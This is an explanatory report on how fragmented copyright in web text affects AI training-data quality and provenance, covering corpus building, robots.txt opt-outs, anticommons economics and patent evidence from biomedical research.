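# Fragmented rights in training data and their effect on dataset quality and provenance

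## What is training data, and who holds rights in it?

Training data is the text, images, code and other material from which an AI model learns. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, most of this material is writing published on the web, such as news reports, blog posts, product pages and forum threads. Its authors and publishers generally keep legal rights in it. A rightsholder is a person or firm with a legal right to permit or refuse the copying of a work, and the training data for a single large model has millions of rightsholders. Rights are fragmented when very many rightsholders hold the permissions for one use, as they do here. Whether this fragmentation makes training data worse, and harder for outsiders to check, depends on how developers gather the data, who owns what on an ordinary web page, and what an owner can do to refuse.

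### How developers build a corpus

A training corpus is the collection of text or other data on which a developer trains a model. Developers measure its size in tokens, the words and parts of words into which software splits the text. Collection starts with a crawler, a program that downloads a web page, follows its links and downloads those pages too. Large AI companies run their own crawlers, but many corpora begin with the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. Its November 2026 release holds 2.2 billion pages. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that that month's 2.10 billion pages came from 33.6 million registered domains, an average of about 60 pages each. The number of domains doesn't measure the number of owners, since one firm may run hundreds of domains and one forum may carry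 the words of a million people.

Most of a raw crawl is of no use for training. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published the full recipe for one of its language models in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its web text went through these steps:

| Step | What it removed | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text from 104 Common Crawl releases, up to the end of 2024 | – | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | Spam, adult pages, very short or very long pages, pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
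| Exact duplicates | Pages with identical text | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicates | The same text under a different header or footer | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Menus and boilerplate, mostly inside pages that stayed | 9.7 billion |

Fewer than 4 in 100 documents passed these steps, none of which depended on who owned a page. Software then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 bands by quality score. To decide how much to take from each group, the team trained many very small models on different mixtures, tested them, and calculated from the results which mixture would do best. The final mixture contained 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 76% of them, academic PDFs 14% and program code 7%, with mathematical pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia making up the rest. The team wanted more code than it had, so it repeated much of it, turning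 a pool of 137 billion tokens into 409 billion in the mixture.

Books and text that a developer has paid for can enter at the same stage. The listed sources for the Olmo 3 mixture include neither commercially published books nor text under a paid licence. Commercial developers publish much less about their mixtures, and some of what outsiders know comes from disputes and deals. *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?*, a legal survey by Botero Arcila, describes a 2023 lawsuit in which seventeen fiction writers accused OpenAI of training on their work. It also reports that the forum site Reddit began to require a separate agreement, most likely for a fee, from developers who use its data feed commercially.

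Code is treated somewhat differently from web text, because programmers often attach a standard licence to what they publish. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), the report on another openly documented model, describes a corpus built around Common Crawl text, with a code collection that keeps only projects under permissive licences. Ordinary web pages seldom carry a licence label that a filter could read.

### The rights in one news page

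A newspaper's web page might contain an article by a freelance reporter, a photograph from a picture agency and forty comments from readers. Copyright arises when someone creates an original text or photograph, and in most countries the author doesn't have to register it. It protects the wording of the article and the photograph itself. As Botero Arcila notes, it generally doesn't protect facts, so anyone may report the article's facts in other words.

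If a staff reporter had written the piece, the newspaper would normally own the copyright or control its use. A freelancer usually keeps the copyright and sells the newspaper a licence to publish, which may or may not cover other uses. In New York Times v. Tasini (2001), the US Supreme Court held that publishers had infringed freelancers' copyrights by placing their articles in electronic databases without separate permission. Similarly, the newspaper pays to show the photograph but usually gains no right to let a third party copy it. Each reader owns the copyright in any comment original enough to qualify, while the site's terms typically give the newspaper a broad licence to display it.

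European law adds two rights that can belong to firms that did not write the material. A 2019 directive gives press publishers in the EU a two-year right over online services' use of their publications, separate from the author's copyright. The database right, which dates from 1996 and has no equivalent in American law, belongs to whoever invests substantially in collecting, checking or presenting a body of material. It allows them to forbid the extraction of a substantial part for fifteen years. A newspaper's archive of election results might qualify even though each result is a bare fact.

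Contract law may also apply, because many sites publish terms of use that forbid automated copying. Botero Arcila considers it an open question whether copying despite those terms is legal. Privacy law protects people who may own no copyright, such as anyone named in the article. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered a temporary ban on ChatGPT, partly because it saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the system.

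A developer who wanted full permission for this one page might therefore need consent from the freelancer, the agency, the newspaper and forty readers, and could easily contact only the newspaper. The list also depends on the use, because a text corpus doesn't need the photograph and an image corpus needs little else.

On many web pages, the operator owns little of the text. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three widely used corpora. They estimated that sites hosting mainly their users' posts supply between 28% and 40% of the tokens, depending on the corpus. The margins of error are as large as 33 percentage points either way, so the figures show only that such sites are a sizeable source.

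### What robots.txt can and cannot express

The usual way to turn a crawler away is a robots.txt file, a plain text file at the top level of a website in which the operator asks named automated visitors to stay away from all or part of the site. Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published it as a formal standard in Koster's *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2022). The newspaper's file might look like this:

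```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /archive/
```

The first group disallows the whole site for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data. The second disallows only the archive for every other crawler. A crawler follows the group that names it, or the asterisk group if none does. If neither exists, no rules apply and the crawler may fetch the whole site. Koster's standard describes these as rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization".

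The file covers a site, or paths within it, and only the operator can edit it, so the freelancer in the example cannot add a line. The newspaper's refusal also doesn't apply to copies of the article on other sites. When the Olmo 3 team removed duplicates, it grouped near-identical pages across domains and kept whichever copy the crawler had fetched last. An article that its first publisher has closed to crawlers can therefore stay in a corpus through a reprint, recorded under the reprint's address. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, a draft extension of the standard, observe that a preference embedded in a work would travel with it, but plain text has no standard way to carry one. A registry could instead identify the work itself. Common Crawl describes one with 6.5 million entries, but these are open works, so it helps a developer looking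 for usable text and does little for a freelancer who wants to refuse.

The rules also identify crawlers by name, and site operators sometimes get the names wrong. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of the sites they studied had blocked two names that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does not recognise as its own, but had not blocked the company's real crawler. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that some publishers have stopped listing individual crawlers and now disallow bots by default. This can also shut out archives and academic researchers.

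Naming a crawler in robots.txt doesn't specify which uses a site permits. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, a proposal for a richer format, notes that robots.txt cannot separate training from search indexing or from fetching a page to answer a live question. It also cannot state a price or a licence, or verify that a visitor calling itself GPTBot is GPTBot. Chowdhury gives the example of Google, whose crawler serves both search and AI products, so a site that needs search visitors cannot refuse the AI use.

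*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes a robots.txt line with separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training, introduced by Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of websites. The draft by Illyes and Thomson would let a site write "train-ai=n" in robots.txt for some or all of its pages. A crawler would apply the version of the file in force when it fetched a page, so a new refusal would not apply to text already in a corpus. Both kinds of preference remain requests, and the IETF working group on these preferences is not creating any technical means of enforcement, according to its notes.

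*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how far crawlers comply with robots.txt. In early 2025, the researchers put successively stricter versions of the file on one busy university website for two weeks each. The strictest version barred most bots from every page. Under it, each bot's score was the share of its requests that went to robots.txt itself, so a fully compliant bot would score 1. The average was 0.26, but compliance varied widely. GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot both scored 1.0, while Bytespider, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 0.03. The study covered only one site, and some of the bots that appeared not to comply may have been impostors using another bot's name.

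Compliance can also differ between two bots from one company. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, reports that the bot that loads pages for ChatGPT has been reaching sites that disallow it. In the EU, a refusal can also have legal effect through a right to opt out of text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns.

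### What "quality" means, and what an auditor needs

Writers who say that rightsholders' refusals harm the quality of training data may mean several things by quality, including the number of tokens, the coverage of subjects and languages, and freshness. The Olmo 3 team considered a source for the main stage of training only if it could yield enough tokens to affect the model, and kept small but valuable sources for later stages. A developer can also narrow coverage without any rightsholder objecting, as Olmo 3's filter for English text does. Freshness can differ between sources in the same dataset. Olmo 3's web pages run to December 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023.

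Factual accuracy is the hardest of the four to measure, and a "quality score" usually measures something else. Olmo 3's quality score came from a classifier, a program that sorts text by its likeness to examples. Its good examples were chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations, and its bad examples were a sample of ordinary web text. A confident, well-organised falsehood could score well. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on organising web text, lists factual accuracy as a separate criterion for comparing corpora. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), on a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, describes cleaning as an attempt to keep high-quality text "under some notion of quality". Refusals could affect accuracy if careful publishers refuse more often than careless ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) examines this possibility by comparing the robots.txt files of reputable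 and misinformation sites.

The four can change independently. Losing one large newspaper would barely change a corpus's token count but might remove a lot of recent, fact-checked reporting.

Provenance is the record of where data came from, on what terms, when someone collected it and how they changed it. The terms are the part most often missing. *CORTEX* lists Common Crawl's terms of use under "Data License", and these allow use for any purpose, including commercial ones. Those terms govern the archive but do not settle what the freelancer, the agency or the readers agreed to.

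Auditability is how far an outsider can check what a model was trained on and whether the developer followed the terms for using that data. A developer that keeps excellent records but shows them to nobody has good provenance and poor auditability. The Olmo 3 team released its training mixtures, so an outsider can search them for a given article. However, these mixtures are reconstructions of the data the model was trained on, and finding the article in them would not show whether its author had consented.

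### The claim as a chain

The claim under test has three parts. First, so many people own pieces of the web that permission to use the text costs more to get than the text is worth to a developer. Second, developers respond by dropping the text, replacing it (often with synthetic data, which a model has written or rewritten), or using it secretly. Third, models then become less reliable and harder for outsiders to audit.

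Each link can fail while the others hold. The first fails wherever developers don't need permission. Developers argue in American courts that they don't, citing fair use, which allows some copying without consent. The first link also fails if a few large owners hold most of the text that matters, since a handful of contracts would then be enough.

The closest evidence for the second link comes from Longpre and colleagues, who argue that refusals, if developers honour them, will shrink the supply of text and shift it away from news and forums and toward older material. But refusal does not depend on fragmented rights, since a newspaper that owned everything on its site could refuse just as easily as one that owned half of it. Developers also drop, replace and conceal data for reasons unrelated to ownership. The Olmo 3 filters discarded most of the web regardless of who had written it, and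 a company may hide its sources from competitors whether or not it has paid for them.

The third link has two parts, reliability and auditability, and one can fall without the other. Dropping a newspaper may make a model less reliable on recent events while making its corpus easier to inspect. The loss of reliability may be small, since copyright does not cover facts and the same event usually appears on many sites, some of them open to crawlers. A corpus of openly licensed text, such as the Common Pile, is about as easy to inspect as a corpus can be, but experiments would have to show whether a model trained on it is less reliable. When a developer conceals its sources, the model still trains on all the text, but auditors can check almost nothing.

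## Why might many owners lead to too little use?

The idea that scattered permissions can keep something valuable out of use comes from *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (Heller, 1998), which set out to explain why many storefronts in Moscow stood empty while the kiosks on the pavement outside were full of goods. Privatisation had divided the rights in a single shop among several holders. One might have the right to sell the premises, another to lease them out and a third to occupy them. A shopkeeper needed all of them to agree, so any one of them could stop the project. Heller called such a shop anticommons property, meaning a resource that people use too little because too many owners can each refuse or charge for its use. This is the reverse of the older problem of the commons, in which people use a resource such as an open fishery too much because nobody can keep anyone else out.

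*Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia* (Sawers, 2010) disputes Heller's reading of Moscow. It points out that a kiosk needs far less capital than a shop, which matters where traders can hardly borrow. Taxes, corruption and organised crime also discouraged traders from growing. Kiosks might therefore have flourished beside empty shops even if each shop had had one owner. It is similarly hard to blame divided ownership for unused training text, since developers filter out most web pages regardless of who owns them.

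Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg applied the idea to medicine in an article in *Science* the same year. American universities had been patenting basic research findings since the 1980s. A company developing a drug might need licences to many of these patents, each adding to the cost. Or the owner of a research tool might license it only in exchange for rights over whatever the user went on to discover, so several owners could have claims on a product that did not yet exist. In both cases the company needs every licence, and the theory depends on this. Field evidence is needed to determine whether these problems slowed research.

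### The price of n permissions

Heller remarked that nobody had written a formal economic model of the problem, and Buchanan and Yoon supplied one in *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000). They imagine a vacant lot next to a village, where drivers want to park. One person sells green permits, another sells red permits, and a driver needs one of each. The two sellers set their prices separately.

In the simplest version, the most anyone would pay to park is 1, and the share of drivers who park at a total price P is Q = 1 − P. Suppose n owners each sell a permit that every driver needs. One owner charges p and earns p × (1 − P), where P is the sum of all n prices. If that owner raises p slightly, the drivers who stay pay more, which brings in 1 − P for each unit of increase. Some drivers leave, which costs the owner p for each unit. The owner stops raising the price when the gain equals the loss, at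 p = 1 − P. Every owner does the same sum, so adding up the n prices gives P = n(1 − P). Therefore:

P = n/(n + 1) and Q = 1/(n + 1)

The owners' joint revenue is P × Q, or n/(n + 1)².

| Owners | Price each charges | Total price | Use | Joint revenue | Compared with one owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 89% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 36% |

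Each of the nine owners charges a fifth of what a single owner would, yet the total price is nearly twice as high and only a fifth as many drivers park. The owners also earn less in total, and as the number of owners grows, both use and revenue approach zero.

Each owner sets a price without counting the losses it causes the others. Suppose two owners agree to charge 0.25 each, which together equals what a single owner would charge, and each earns 0.125. If one raises its price to 0.375, use falls from 0.5 to 0.375. That owner's earnings rise by about 0.016 to 0.141, while the other's fall by about 0.031 to 0.094. The other owner then has a reason to raise its price too, and they settle at a third each. Each then earns about 0.111, less than under the agreement.

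Buchanan and Yoon assume that the owners cannot make a binding agreement. With nine owners this is a strong assumption, because each would earn nearly three times as much if they set a joint price and shared the proceeds. It is much easier to believe with a million owners.

They also let drivers return a permit for a refund if the two together cost too much. Without refunds, the problem gets worse. If a developer had paid eight of nine owners, the ninth could demand almost the whole value of the project, because the eight licences are worthless alone. This is holdout, in which an owner refuses to agree, or demands a high price, because the project needs that owner's consent. Some owners may not want money at all. Buchanan and Yoon mention the "genuine zealot", who turns down any offer and, as a permit seller, would close the lot even if everyone else were reasonable.

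A parking lot gets crowded, so in the parking-lot model a single owner's price is efficient because it limits the number of cars. Copying an article for training, however, leaves it just as usable for everyone else. Any price that turns away a user who would have benefited therefore loses that benefit, and the economic case for letting an owner charge is that someone has to pay for the writing.

### Most texts can replace one another

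The parking result holds because a driver needs both permits. Buchanan and Yoon compare the sellers to two monopolists, one selling left shoes and the other right shoes. Economists call such goods complements. *Fragmentation in Property* presents a more general model in which underuse increases with the number of owners and with the value users lose when they cannot combine the pieces. Patents on the parts of one product fit this description well, since a drug or phone that lacks one licence may be unsaleable.

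Once a developer has a great deal of text, most training texts are close substitutes, so another page will do nearly as well as a missing one. An article of 1,000 tokens would make up about one part in six billion of the Olmo 3 mixture. Matthew Sag, a law professor, puts the contribution of any single work to a trillion-token corpus at approximately zero. Lutes (2025), in *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, a collection of economists' essays from the US Copyright Office, adds that each extra piece of data improves a model less than the one before.

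The pricing result reverses for substitutes. Suppose a developer needs one of two articles that would serve equally well. If one owner asks 30 cents, the other can win the sale by asking 29, and the price falls toward the cost of making a deal. A single owner of both articles would charge more. Dividing substitutes among many owners therefore makes them cheaper, and if making a deal cost nothing, developers would use more of them. An owner who refuses to sell at any price can withhold only one article, and the developer can use the other.

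This argument applies to texts one at a time and weakens when many owners refuse together. In Lutes's example, newspapers charge for training and online forums do not. The newspapers' bargaining power then depends on how much worse a model becomes when its developer switches to forum discussions of the same events. A developer can easily replace one newspaper with another, but may have no good replacement for all of them. A group that bargained for all newspapers could then charge more than its members could separately.

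Some owners have holdout power on their own. Leading medical publishers are a likely case. If three of them hold journals that a developer of a medical model needs, the formula for n = 3 gives a total price of 0.75 and half the use that would occur under a single owner. The developer could partly replace the journals with textbooks and open-access papers, which restate many of the findings. In a language with few speakers, one or two publishers might own most of the books, and the web might offer little else of similar quality. A developer could repeat the books it has, as the Olmo 3 team did with code, but the repeats would contain nothing new.

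Holdout is also possible when a developer builds a product around one source, such as an assistant for the writers of a television series that learns from the show's past scripts. But Lutes uses this example to argue that bargaining is practical in such cases, even if the price is high. The developer knows exactly who owns the scripts and can negotiate before starting, and an owner with this much power is usually one of only a few.

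A developer that trains on works before seeking permission is in a weaker position. It can't simply give a text back, because there is no practical way to trace what one work contributed to a finished model. In the United States, the owner of a registered work can also claim statutory damages, which are awarded for each infringed work and require no proof of harm. Lutes warns that such claims could bankrupt some developers, and that a settlement would in principle need the agreement of many owners. Courts can reduce that problem by letting one case cover a whole class of owners. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest copyright recovery so far, $1.5 billion from Anthropic, which followed a ruling that the company had infringed copyright when it downloaded books before training.

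### The cost of asking

Permission can be expensive even when no owner can hold out for a higher price. A transaction cost is the cost of finding an owner, agreeing terms and keeping records, apart from the price paid. Suppose a developer wants a million works, each worth 2 euros to it, and the transaction cost is 30 euros per owner, however many works the owner has. Half of the works belong to 500 publishers and half to 500,000 individuals.

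| | 500 publishers | 500,000 individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Works per owner | 1,000 | 1 |
| Total value to the developer | €1 million | €1 million |
| Cost of clearing every owner | €15,000 | €15 million |
| Value minus cost | €985,000 | −€14 million |

The developer licenses the publishers' half but not the individuals' half. Approaching an owner is worthwhile only if their works are worth more than 30 euros to the developer. If owners charge nothing, the developer breaks even on an owner with 15 works. If they charged 50 cents a work, the developer would gain 1.50 euros on each and the break-even would rise to 20 works.

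The figures are invented, but developers have made deals that work the same way. Lutes notes that the company behind Stable Audio, a music generator, licensed over 800,000 audio files from a single library. The parties probably bargained over the files' average value rather than valuing each one, which spreads the cost of one negotiation over all of them.

The developer never asks the individuals, so those who would have agreed for nothing are left out along with those who would have refused. The individuals' half therefore goes unused even though nobody is greedy or obstinate and there is none of the pricing behaviour in the parking lot. The loss depends on the 30-euro cost of clearing each owner, which might fall. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, describe a system in which AI agents negotiate access, credit and payment for creators and users.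 If agents cut the cost to 1 euro, all 500,000 individuals would be worth approaching, though Jurcys and Fenwick expect such agents to create market failures of their own.

Lutes distinguishes two reasons why a developer and an owner might not make a deal. Transaction costs may be too high, in which case a cheaper way of dealing would help both sides. Or the work may be worth less to the developer than the owner wants for it, in which case no deal is the right outcome, because forcing one would destroy value. The two cases look the same from outside, so an unlicensed corpus of blog posts is evidence of an anticommons only if the bloggers would have accepted a price that developers would have paid.

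The data that drops out also differs from the data that stays. Publishers hold the rights to news and books, while individuals hold the rights to forum posts, product reviews and personal blogs. Cooper and colleagues argue that data with a clear licence status is very likely a non-random, unrepresentative part of what developers could otherwise obtain. A forum operator can partly close the gap by selling access to all its users' posts in one contract. But the users keep the copyright, so, as Sag notes, Reddit could never sue an AI company for infringing it.

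### Who has to act

When asking for permission costs more than a work is worth, the default rule decides whether developers may use it. An opt-in rule lets them use a work only if its owner agrees, while an opt-out rule lets them use it unless the owner objects. Lutes divides owners into those who would bother to agree, those who would bother to refuse, and those for whom neither is worth the effort. Changing the default affects the outcome only for the last group, which may be very large.

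Suppose filling in a form takes an individual in the example 3 euros' worth of time. Under opt-in, nobody would do so for a payment of at most 2 euros, so all 500,000 works stay out. Under opt-out, only owners who dislike the use by more than 3 euros would object. If most of the others hardly care, their works add nearly 2 euros each to the total value, and opt-out is much better. But someone who would give 2.50 euros to keep a story out of a model also does nothing, and using that story causes a net loss of 50 cents. Opt-out therefore replaces underuse with some overuse. Which is worse depends on how strongly ordinary owners object, which Lutes treats as an open empirical question.

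### Copyright rules when nobody can negotiate

Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, models the extreme case in which developers and owners cannot negotiate at all before training. He justifies this assumption by the number of works involved, the difficulty of tracing what each one adds, and the usual obstacles to a bargain, such as one side knowing more than the other. He then compares how different copyright rules affect the quality of original works and of the AI product.

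The model has a very large number of creators, each with a separate audience, and one AI developer. Each creator chooses the quality of a work, and the developer chooses the quality of its product. Better works cost creators more to produce. Training on these works lowers the developer's cost of reaching any given quality, and a parameter γ measures the strength of this effect. The product may also leak, meaning that someone who buys it can sometimes get the content of an original work without paying the creator, which reduces what readers will pay for the original. The creators and the developer learn how much each work leaks only after they have invested.

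If there is no copyright protection, the developer trains on everything. Each creator expects to lose income to leakage and makes a poorer work. If average leakage is L, the quality of original works is ¼ × (1 − L). Under full protection, quality returns to ¼. But the developer faces heavy damages for using a work and has no way to buy permission, so it trains on none of them and its product is worse. With the specific cost functions Gans chose, society is better off without protection if:

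γ > L² / (2(1 − L))

One case shows how much depends on those functions. If L is one half, creators without protection make works half as good as they would with it. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.25 for γ, at which training on every work cuts the cost of reaching a given AI quality by only about 3%. Any larger saving favours leaving works unprotected. The threshold is low partly because leakage also benefits readers who would never have paid for the original, so the net social value of original works falls by a quarter rather than a half. In this example the AI product is also worth eight times as much to society as all the original works together, so a 3% improvement in it makes up for the loss. Someone who valued news and books more highly would get a different answer from the same model.

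Gans prefers a rule that lets the developer train on everything but allows a creator whose work leaks beyond a set threshold to claim the lost profits afterwards. Creators keep more of their incentive to write well, and the developer can still use all the text. Gans finds that society does best when the threshold is low, provided that the developer can pay the damages and stay in business. He concedes that his model leaves out the cost of working out damages. The rule also depends on auditability, since owners will find it harder to bring a claim if they can't learn whether a developer used their work.

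The assumption that nobody can negotiate fits the 500,000 individuals in the licensing example much better than the 500 publishers. Gans limits it to large models that draw on very many sources. In separate work, he finds that copyright protection can be desirable when the parties can bargain, especially if they negotiate before training. Together, his results suggest different rules for large and small owners, which a copyright law that treats every author alike does not provide.

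### Do opt-outs protect too much?

Bertin Martens, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argued in a 2024 working paper that the EU's opt-out gives rightsholders too much protection. Copyright exists so that authors can recover the cost of creating a work. If training does not replace sales of the work, its author doesn't need a further right to charge for training or refuse it. Each refusal also leaves developers with less data, which is a loss for everyone who would have used a better model, most of whom have nothing to do with publishing.

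Cooper and colleagues, including Martens, add that opt-outs can remove the legal basis for large-scale collection and make it hard to tell which data a developer may use. They cite research finding that countries with less restrictive copyright tend to do better in AI innovation. Such countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about copyright itself.

The reply is that unpaid use weakens the incentive to write, because training can reduce sales. Lutes gives the example of a reader who asks a chatbot to summarise a newspaper's stories for the day and expand on the interesting ones, and who then has less reason to subscribe. Research on internet piracy, which offers a rough guide to the size of such effects, found that each unauthorised copy displaced less than one legal sale, and that the lost revenue reduced the quantity and quality of new work. Chatbot answers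 may replace fewer sales than pirated films did, since they seldom reproduce a whole work.

A study published by the European Parliament (2025) provides more direct evidence, reporting that creators produce less after learning that AI developers train on their works. This supports the reply, but it doesn't establish that payment would restore the output. Some creators may care more about credit or control over how others use their work, as Lutes suggests. The study also partly supports Martens, because it treats copyright as a way to encourage future work rather than to insure income from existing work. On that view, paying for an old archive would do little for incentives. The two sides therefore disagree most about new writing, where a rule that adds text to this year's corpus might reduce the text available in later years.

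Owners can also keep publishing but restrict access. A site funded by advertising may put its articles behind a paywall to force developers to pay, and readers then lose access as well. According to Cooper and colleagues, news organisations and image libraries are already moving new material behind paywalls or into exclusive deals.

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, model a slower effect. As an AI model improves, people rely on it more when they write, their work becomes more alike, and training on that work makes later models worse. They also find that the market fails creators more severely the more innovative they are, which they call an "originality penalty". In a conference version of the research, Shahshahani (2026) argues that free use and strict property rights would both fail, and proposes data intermediaries between creators and AI firms.

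Fagan (2026) offers a narrower test for when the law should step in with a standard licence. The content must have demonstrable value for training, its owners must have good reason to withdraw it if nobody pays, and voluntary bargaining must fail. The publishers in the licensing example do not meet the last condition, because a developer can afford to negotiate with them. Most forum users do not meet the second, because they never wrote for money. The test best fits people in between, such as a freelance reporter or specialist blogger who writes for a living, might well stop publishing openly, and owns too few works for any developer to contact them.

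## Have scattered rights reduced use in other fields?

In the parking-lot model, everyone who wants a space parks if nobody can charge, half of them park if there is one owner, and a tenth park if there are nine. Exclusivity, an owner's power to refuse or charge, causes the drop from everyone to half, and fragmentation causes the further drop to a tenth. Researchers who compare protected works with free ones therefore measure exclusivity. To measure fragmentation, they would have to compare works with one owner to similar works with several, and few have done so.

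Most of the evidence comes from biomedical research, where Heller and Eisenberg predicted in 1998 that scattered patent rights could reduce use, and where public records show who has patented what.

### Citations before and after a patent

A scientist who discovers something useful can both publish it and patent it. The article usually appears within months, while the patent takes years, and before 2001 the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted the patents. Other scientists could therefore start using a finding freely and learn only later that somebody owned it. *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?* (Murray and Stern, 2005) used this delay as a natural experiment. Murray and Stern took all 340 research articles published in *Nature Biotechnology* from 1997 to 1999 and found a matching US patent for 169 of them. The patent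 arrived about three years after the article on average. They then counted each article's citations per year up to 2002.

Citations to any article rise and then fade, so Murray and Stern compared citations to each patented article with those expected for an article of the same age in the same year. After the patent was granted, citations fell 9 to 17% below the expected level, depending on the method. If each missing citation stands for a missing project, scientists gave up the same share of the projects that would have built on the article. Four years after the grant, the gap had grown to more than 25%.

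These figures mainly measure the effect of exclusivity, because each article had one matching patent. Murray and Stern also found that citations fell by about 6% more for each standard deviation increase in the number of earlier patents the matching patent cited. This bears on fragmentation because a patent that cites many earlier patents probably belongs to a crowded field, where a user may need several licences. But crowded fields may differ in other ways, such as how quickly researchers move on to something new.

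The result may also be specific to one period. Sampat and Williams (2015) note in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* that later work by Murray, Stern and a colleague found the decline only in the first few years after the journal's founding.

### The one estimate for the number of owners

Huang and Murray (2009), in *Does Patent Strategy Shape the Long-Run Supply of Public Knowledge?*, came much closer to measuring fragmentation. They applied the same before-and-after method to 1,279 articles that each disclosed a human gene sequence later claimed in a patent. A DNA sequence identifies a gene exactly, so they could find every other patent on the same gene and see who held each one.

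Citations fell by 5% after the patent was granted. The number of patents on a gene explained little of this fall. Citations fell by about 7% for genes with one patent and 9% for genes with five to seven, but there was no reliable fall for genes with two to four patents or more than seven. The number of owners mattered more. Going from one owner to two reduced citations by a further 3.5%.

That figure comes from an index equal to 1 minus the sum of the owners' squared shares. The index is 0 for one owner and 0.5 for two equal owners, and it approaches 1 as the number of equal owners grows. Citations fell by a further 7% for each full unit of the index. This implies a drop of 6.3% for ten equal owners and never more than 7%, however many there are. The estimate is informative about two or three owners but provides almost no information about the numbers involved in a training corpus. It is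 also far below the parking-lot model's prediction that a second owner cuts use by a third.

Even the apparent 3.5% effect of having more owners may partly reflect the genes' commercial value. Citations fell by 11% for genes linked to cancer and by 4% for other genes, so commercial value seems to make a patent more of an obstacle. Commercially valuable genes are also the ones that several firms would be likely to patent.

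### Scientists who don't look

*Patents, Material Transfers and Access to Research Inputs in Biomedical Research* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2005) reports a survey on whether patents stop research. It went to 1,125 biomedical researchers in universities, hospitals, non-profit institutes and government laboratories, and 414 replied. Of the 381 who said whether they had used knowledge covered by someone else's patent in the previous two years, only 32 believed they had. Most of the 32 asked the owner for permission, and five went ahead without asking. Nobody abandoned a project because of a patent. Four changed their approach, and five had a delay of more than a month. Only one reported a fee, of no more than $100.

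One reason for these low numbers is that only 5% of the researchers regularly checked for patents. In Madey v. Duke (2002), a US appeals court had made clear that universities had no general exemption from patent law, but only 2% of respondents had started checking since then. Universities had warned 22% of respondents to respect patents, but those respondents were hardly more likely to check (5.9%) than the rest (4.5%).

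Because a survey can easily miss projects that nobody started, Walsh and colleagues asked each researcher about the last major project they had seriously considered but decided not to pursue. Patents were an important reason for 3%, and lack of funding for 62%.

The researchers had much more trouble getting physical materials, such as cloned genes and proteins, from other laboratories. The most recent request had failed in 19% of cases, and 8% of requests held up research for more than a month. Failed requests between academics led to about one abandoned project a year for every nine researchers. Laboratories that refused mostly cited the time and cost of supplying the material, or scientific competition, and they were no more likely to refuse if the material was patented. Possession therefore mattered more than the law, because a laboratory can withhold a cloned gene by doing nothing, while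 a patent owner has to discover the use and then act against it.

The survey has two important limits. Industry scientists checked for patents more often and ran into problems with them more often, although some were competing with the patent's owner. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that a survey of laboratory scientists provides little evidence on whether drug developers need too many licences, which was Heller and Eisenberg's main concern. Project directors and company lawyers would know more about this.

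### Celera, the mouse and the gene patents

Around 2000, two teams were sequencing the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put its data on an open website within a day. Celera, a private company, sold its data and required firms to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery they made with it. Celera relied on contracts rather than patents, and its protection of a gene ended once the public project had sequenced that gene too. By 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene.

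Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had held with other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, the Celera genes averaged 1.2 publications each on their links to diseases and other traits, while the others averaged 2.1. About 3% of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

Celera's genes might have been less promising to begin with, so Williams also tested whether research on a gene increased after Celera's protection ended, and whether genes that Celera held for longer did worse. Across the tests, the protection reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%. The gap was still there in 2009, which is striking because the protection lasted two years at most and everyone knew it would end. Williams cautions that Celera's entry may have sped up the sequencing of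 the whole genome, a benefit these estimates leave out.

DuPont had similar control over the Oncomouse, a mouse that Harvard scientists had engineered to develop cancer. Murray and Stern write that the company, which held the exclusive patent licence, demanded royalties on later discoveries, oversight of publications and limits on sharing the mice between laboratories. In 1999 it agreed to easier terms for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Williams cites research which found that after DuPont's rights over engineered mice were lifted, citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20 to 40% relative to papers on other mice.

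Celera and DuPont were both single owners. Many organisations held ordinary gene patents, and the evidence on those is quite different. Sampat and Williams linked the DNA sequences in US patent applications to scientific publications, clinical trials and diagnostic tests on the same genes. They found that genes which later received patents had already attracted more research and investment, so a simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes would mostly reflect which genes were already considered valuable.

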